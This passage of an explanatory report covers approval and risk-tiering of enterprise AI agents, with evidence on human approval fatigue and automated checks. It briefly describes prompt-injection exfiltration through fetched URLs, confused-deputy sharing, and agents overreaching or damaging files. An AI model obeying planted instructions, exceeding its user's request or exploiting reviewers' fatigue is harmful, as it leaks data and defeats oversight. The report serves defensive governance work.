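The extra speed can still do harm. Suppose a salary list sits unnoticed in a folder that every employee can open. An agent that searches all the folders its user can open may return the list to the first employee who asks what a colleague earns. The agent hasn't changed any file, but the company can't undo the disclosure. OpenAI makes a related point about an agent that drafts replies to customers, which is that requiring approval before a message goes out doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop it from disclosing them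 by another permitted route.

Sharing can make this worse. If a shared agent uses its maker's access instead of its user's, anyone with the link can act through the maker's access, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Microsoft therefore has good reason to ask whose identity an agent uses.

A tool that only reads can also send information out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to an outside server, and hidden instructions could lead it to include confidential text in that address. The baseline's network limits reduce this risk, but a tiering rule based only on whether an agent reads or writes doesn't account for it. The retailer should reserve green for agents that read only what every intended user may see and can't contact unapproved destinations.

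### Low-risk agents can combine into a risky one

ARC gives a group of connected agents the highest risk tier of any member. This works when one member is dangerous, but a group of low-risk agents is still rated low-risk, whatever they can do together.

Agents that pass requests or notes to each other can together have all three abilities in the lethal trifecta, even if each agent has only one and is in a low tier. Taking the highest score on each dimension wouldn't reveal this. The retailer needs to apply a separate test for combinations of abilities, such as Meta's, to the connected group as if it were a single agent.

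IMDA recommends finding such groups through taint tracing, which means mapping an agentic system's workflows and following how untrusted data could move through them. By default, MSD restricts agents that come with outside vendors' software to those vendors' own products, which prevents many connections.

### When to review an agent again

An agent's tier can become wrong after approval if an update gives a connector new abilities. It can also become wrong without any change to the agent, for example when someone adds confidential files to a folder it reads.

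Microsoft relies partly on owners to attest to their agents periodically. This removes abandoned agents, but an owner who hasn't noticed a connector's new abilities will probably confirm the agent anyway, so specific changes should also trigger a review. Together, AWS, OpenAI, Liu and colleagues and *Maker guide* support most of the triggers in this table. The last trigger follows from the problem of combinations.

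| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new action in an existing one | The payment connector can now change bank details |
| Access to more sensitive data | The agent can search all customers' records |
| Less human involvement | Staff stop approving drafts |
| A wider audience | A personal agent becomes available to a whole department |
| A different model | The provider replaces the version that the retailer tested |
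| Looser limits | The support team asks to raise the $200 limit |
| A new environment or set of permissions | The agent moves from an isolated server to a laptop |
| A connection to another agent | The refund agent can pass tasks to the email agent |

The agent can keep running during the review. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them, so the refund agent could still issue refunds while the bank details action is blocked.

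Too many full reviews would bring back the queue that tiering was meant to shorten. If each of the retailer's 10,000 agents triggered one 30-minute review a quarter, the work would occupy about 11 people full-time. AWS's approach of tiering the change itself avoids much of this work, because reviewers look only at what is new.

Risk can also rise during a single task. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that assigns each task to one of three tiers before it starts, based on factors such as the type of operation and the number of objects involved. The system raises the tier if the agent doing the work chooses a tool that writes data during a light-tier task, or if the task spreads to several records. Only a coordinating agent, not the agent doing the work, can lower the tier, and only once the cause of the increase has been resolved. If the coordinating agent relies on a language model,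 a fixed rule should determine the final decision.

### A security tier is not a legal category

An agent with a green outcome can still be high-risk under the EU AI Act, which imposes binding obligations on high-risk systems and defines that class mainly by what people use a system for. For example, a security review might give a low rating to an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants for one recruiter, because it doesn't change any records or send anything out. Under the Act, that use would normally make it high-risk. A coding agent with access to production servers belongs in the strictest security tier but usually falls outside the Act's high-risk class. The refund agent probably falls outside that class too, in all four versions.

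An agent that ranks applicants isn't exempt from the Act's high-risk class just because it is an agent. Liu and colleagues do argue, however, that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their spread.

The high-risk obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

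Other legal requirements vary by country. Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent, which helps staff with IT, personnel and facilities questions, needed an extra review by European works councils because it can access sensitive personal information. The retailer should have a lawyer decide each agent's legal class and should record it separately from the agent's security tier, since scores for reversibility and system reach wouldn't show that an agent ranks job applicants.

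## What fast approval gains and what it risks

Suppose the retailer has 5,000 hours to review its 10,000 agents, or 30 minutes for each. If software approves the 8,000 lowest-risk agents automatically, reviewers can spend two and a half hours on each of the other 2,000. That is a large gain if the software picks the right 8,000 and reviewers would have found little wrong with them in half an hour each. Most arguments about fast approval are about one of these two conditions.

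### Reviewers' time and builders' patience

The consultancy BCG argues that when a company reviews every AI request the same way, low-risk requests take attention from high-risk ones. Teams tired of waiting give up on good ideas or go around the reviewers. BCG would let common, low-risk uses go ahead without approval, and thinks these could make up at least 75% of requests. Familiar uses with somewhat more risk would get a quick check, and experts would study the 5% to 15% that are new or dangerous. BCG gives no data for these percentages, and it sells advice to companies that want such a scheme.

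Bain, another consultancy, says that reviewers who only approve or reject a project at the end often lack the information to weigh its value against its risk, so they ask more questions or decide cautiously.

Cvent, an event software company with 5,500 employees and more than 6,000 agents, has tried something close to BCG's lowest tier. In CXOTalk's *AI Agent Governance*, its chief information officer, Pradeep Mannakkara, says employees can build agents without asking as long as they stay on a platform whose controls the security team has accepted. An internal AI council had been handling many requests one by one, and he says those requests dropped off. The security team still refused a request to test Claude Cowork when it was new because it considered the risk too high for the time being. The interview promotes a framework from the platform's vendor, Glean, and Cvent gives no incident figures.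 Still, Cvent was right to put the controls in place before it stopped requiring approval requests.

### Unsanctioned agents

IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* describes a survey in which 86% of organisations had delayed agent deployments because of concerns about data security and governance. For generative AI in general, the average delay was almost six months.

Unsanctioned use also seems to be common, though companies with something to sell paid for much of the evidence:

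- AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). It found that 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity.
- Okta, which sells identity software, ran its own survey. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, while 90% of executives were confident that they could see which tools their organisation used.
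- The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the IT department's control.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 54% of organisations have between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only its survey and AvePoint's covered agents specifically.

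It is less clear that slow approval causes unsanctioned AI use. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI risks rise* reports the most direct evidence, a survey of 2,000 British and American employees. In it, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. Lenovo's survey also points to missing tools and training. Both results suggest that a good approved option may matter more than how quickly a company approves new ones. None of these figures shows whether companies with faster approval have fewer unsanctioned agents.

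### The case against

The best-documented dispute over instant approval concerns Meta's reviews of new products and features, not agents. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that internal documents described plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review those that involved new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback.

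Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that Meta could streamline its reviews, but expected their quality to suffer if it took automation too far.

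Meta disputes part of this account. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, says in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that AI doesn't make risk decisions there. He says people write rules in advance for decisions that need no discussion, software applies those rules, and anything they don't cover goes to a person. Meta also told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, although the documents showed it considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people.

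*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that Meta was conducting tens of thousands of reviews a year by March 2026. Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check it for accuracy. He says the program identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but he gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether Krieger was right.

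If software decided 27,000 cases a year, even a 1% error rate would mean 270 mistakes. People also make mistakes, but different reviewers tend to overlook different things, while a gap in a rule lets the same risk through every time it occurs. But a company that finds the gap can correct the rule once and use its records to find every earlier case.

Another objection is that the company decides an agent is low-risk before anyone has seen it work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because its builders designed it to work without step-by-step instructions. Slow approval has the same problem, since a reviewer who spends two days on an agent before release hasn't seen it work either. A better response is to make the first approval provisional. Cvent starts with a test stage that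 uses no production data or connections to its other systems. The retailer could limit a new low-risk agent to 20 users for two weeks, then have software compare its logs with what the builder wrote on the form.

Some companies have no fast route. Sacra's *AI Agents Treated as Software* summarises an interview with the anonymous security chief of a Fortune 500 company, who puts agents through the same security, licensing and legal checks as other software and looks more closely at their permissions and actions. The summary doesn't show whether this prevents incidents. Larger studies of changes to ordinary software give a better idea of what such reviews achieve.

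### What formal review achieved for software changes

Many companies require software changes to be approved by a change advisory board, a group outside the development team. *Streamlining change approval*, by the software delivery research programme DORA, summarises findings from 2019. DORA found that formal outside approval was linked to slower delivery, but found no evidence that it was linked to fewer failed changes. Slow approval also leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, that automated tests run continuously, and that companies build security controls into the platform instead of checking them by hand.

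The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied more than a million technology changes that financial companies made in 2019. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which generally got more scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year.

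These figures don't show that the boards were useless. Major changes are more complex, so they might have failed more often without a board, and teams may fix their plans because they know a board will read them. Companies whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year also had proportionally fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk didn't correlate with any improvement.

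The research therefore gives good reason to doubt uniform review, but not review in general. All of it is correlational, and some companies may have added review boards because their systems were already failing. Agents can also fail less visibly than ordinary software. A bad software change often causes an outage that the team notices and reverses, whereas an agent could leak customer records for months while appearing to work normally.

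### When it makes sense to skip a review

A simple model brings these considerations together. Skipping a review is justified when

q × r × L < C

Here q is the chance that an agent has a serious defect, r is the share of such defects that a review would catch, L is the loss from an uncaught defect, and C is the cost of the review and the delay. The left side is the expected loss that a review would prevent.

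The figures below are illustrative and assume that q is 0.02, r is 0.5 and C is $400. This q lies between the FCA's two incident rates, but those rates cover disruptions of every kind, so the rate of serious security defects in agents could be quite different.

| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught defect (L) | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss that a review would prevent | $50 | $5,000 |
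| Cost of the review | $400 | $400 |
| Cheaper choice | Skip the review | Review |

The two choices cost the same when L is $40,000. In this model, mandatory gates matter because they limit L. Without a limit on refunds, one defect in the refund agent might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the agent would need a review. The cap limits wrongful refunds to $10,000 a day, but the total stays below $40,000 only if someone notices the defect within four days. Skipping the review therefore makes sense only with monitoring as well as the cap. Since the cap covers only money, an agent that can read many customers' records may need a review even if its refunds are small.

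#### Where the model fails

The model treats each agent's loss as independent. Suppose instead that the retailer builds 8,000 low-risk agents from one template, which has a 2% chance of containing a defect that costs $5,000 per agent. The expected loss is $800,000, the same as if each agent had an independent 2% chance of the defect. But independent defects would affect about 160 agents, while a defective template would affect all 8,000 and cost $40 million at once, which the retailer might not survive.

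Correlation also makes the template worth reviewing, even if the retailer skips the reviews of individual agents. A single review of the template, with the same 50% chance of catching the defect, would prevent an expected loss of $400,000, so the retailer could spend far more than $400 on it. The gates need the same scrutiny, because a fault in the payment service's cap would remove the limit on L for every refund agent.

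Builders' reactions can also reverse the result. Suppose the retailer reviews 1,000 low-risk agents, and ten builders avoid the delay by running theirs unregistered and without limits. A defect in one of those ten could cost $500,000. The expected loss from them is $100,000, while reviewing the other 990 would prevent only $49,500. This is the best argument for fast approval, but it holds only if an unregistered agent can do that much damage. If the retailer's systems reject borrowed credentials, most of the danger disappears, and the main drawback of a slow review is the delay.

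Finally, r isn't constant. It depends on how much attention reviewers have left, and a long queue of harmless agents uses that attention up.

### How well people review individual actions

Researchers have measured r more directly for people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. People seem more willing to object when they can see what the agent is trying to do.

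Anthropic also had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the vendor inserted a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, these facts don't easily explain so large a gap between the two checks.

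Independent research found people more attentive, though not reliable. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Share of the seven actions that went ahead |
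|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 40% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 46% |
| Rules that the participant wrote beforehand | 60% |

The model in the second group flagged all seven actions, and people approved almost half of them. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. That postponed most decisions until the agent was already working, when people tended to say yes. Some of the seven actions were mild, such as buying $12 travel insurance, so participants may have approved them because they liked the idea.

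Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, which may be why they did better than Anthropic's testers. The wording of a prompt seems to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 cases the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

Sometimes even a clear description of an action isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. A person asked to approve a $180 refund can't tell it is wrong unless the prompt also shows that the customer has already had one.

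Products that learn from past approvals can make the effects of approval fatigue worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. A product that stops prompting after ten approvals could permanently allow an action that a developer approved only because they were tired.

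#### The debate over approving every action

In 2026, several security writers argued that companies should stop relying on people to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats Anthropic's earlier approval figure as an admission that the practice doesn't work as a safety control. In August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported the same argument from the Black Hat conference.

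Mitchell and colleagues agree that current oversight works badly, but blame its design. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention and skills that overseers need, so handing over more decisions to AI could make people less able to step in. They want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them keep track of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their skills in practice.

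Neither side defends a constant stream of prompts, so they disagree less than they seem to. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. In its model of reviewer fatigue, sending more actions to a person can make the whole system less safe. The reviewers were simulated, but the results fit the decline that Anthropic measured in real ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

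This evidence supports the retailer's plan to send staff only the larger refunds, as long as staff see the order's history on the screen. The plan also makes the approval before the agent's release more important, because for the smaller refunds it is the last decision a person makes before the agent pays the customer.

### Who may grant an exception

An agent that fails a rule for fast approval may still be worth running, but it isn't obvious who besides the builder should decide. A security team that decides alone will get the blame for an incident but little credit for useful work, so it has reason to refuse. A business manager with a deadline has reason to approve, because the manager will get credit for the work and little blame for an incident.

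One solution is to let the possible loss determine who approves an exception. In the model above, a department head could accept an exception with a possible loss of up to $40,000, charged to the department's budget, unless security objected. Exceptions with a larger possible loss would need a senior executive's approval and a full review.

Clear criteria make refusals easier to accept. Cvent's security chief, Ben Mayrides, admits that when Mannakkara asked why he disliked a project, he sometimes had only a gut feeling. They now try to agree in advance on the questions that must be answered about a project. OpenAI recommends telling the people who operate an agent which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

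Use of an exception route can also become routine. The FCA found that emergency changes, which go through a shortened review, made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some companies. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than for changes overall. The FCA suggests that this may be because staff took extra care, or because they already had an incident open and didn't record a new one, so the low rate is weak evidence that the shortened review is safe.

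### Who answers for an automatic approval

When a human reviewer approves a bad agent, the company knows whom to ask about it. After an automatic approval, the builder can say that the system allowed the agent, and the security team can say that they never saw it. According to OpenAI's guide, whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. A customer whose data leaks can therefore hold the retailer responsible whether a person or a program approved the agent, but that doesn't settle who inside the company must explain the failure and fix it.

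The retailer could assign responsibility by cause before anything goes wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The builder gave false or careless answers | The builder and the agent's business owner |
| The answers were right, but the rule put a dangerous agent in the low tier | The named owner of the rule |
| A gate failed to enforce its limit | The team that runs the gate |
| The agent changed after approval and nobody reviewed the change | The agent's technical owner |

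Companies are most likely to leave the second row blank. Sherman's statement that people make the risk decisions at Meta is reassuring only if a particular person has approved each rule and has to defend it when it fails. If a language model interprets the rule, that person also has to answer for the model's mistakes. Each approval record should therefore include the rule's version, the facts used and the rule's owner.

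### Measuring the error rate with a sample

Meta told NPR that it audits its automated decisions. Random checks of automatically approved agents can show the retailer whether any were assigned the wrong tier. If reviewers also give each sampled agent a full review, the share in which they find a serious defect estimates q × r. The model uses this product, so the retailer doesn't have to know q or r separately.

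Suppose reviewers examine 400 of the 8,000 approved agents, at a cost of $160,000 instead of the $3.2 million it would cost to review them all. They find serious defects in four, or 1%. With C at $400, the break-even loss is $40,000, as before. But with only four defective agents found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the break-even loss could be as low as $16,000 or as high as about $150,000. A cautious retailer would use $16,000 until it had reviewed more agents.

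The sample doesn't show how many defects the reviewers missed. The retailer could estimate this by adding 20 test agents with known defects to the reviewers' queue without telling them which they are, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands. If reviewers caught ten, r would be about 0.5, and the four real defects they found would suggest about eight in the sample and 160 among all 8,000 agents.

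Reviewers should also not know which agents the software has already approved, since that might lead them to expect nothing wrong. The sample should include extra agents from groups where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that can read customer records. The retailer should estimate each group's rate separately. If one group's rate is too high, the retailer can take only that group off the fast route.
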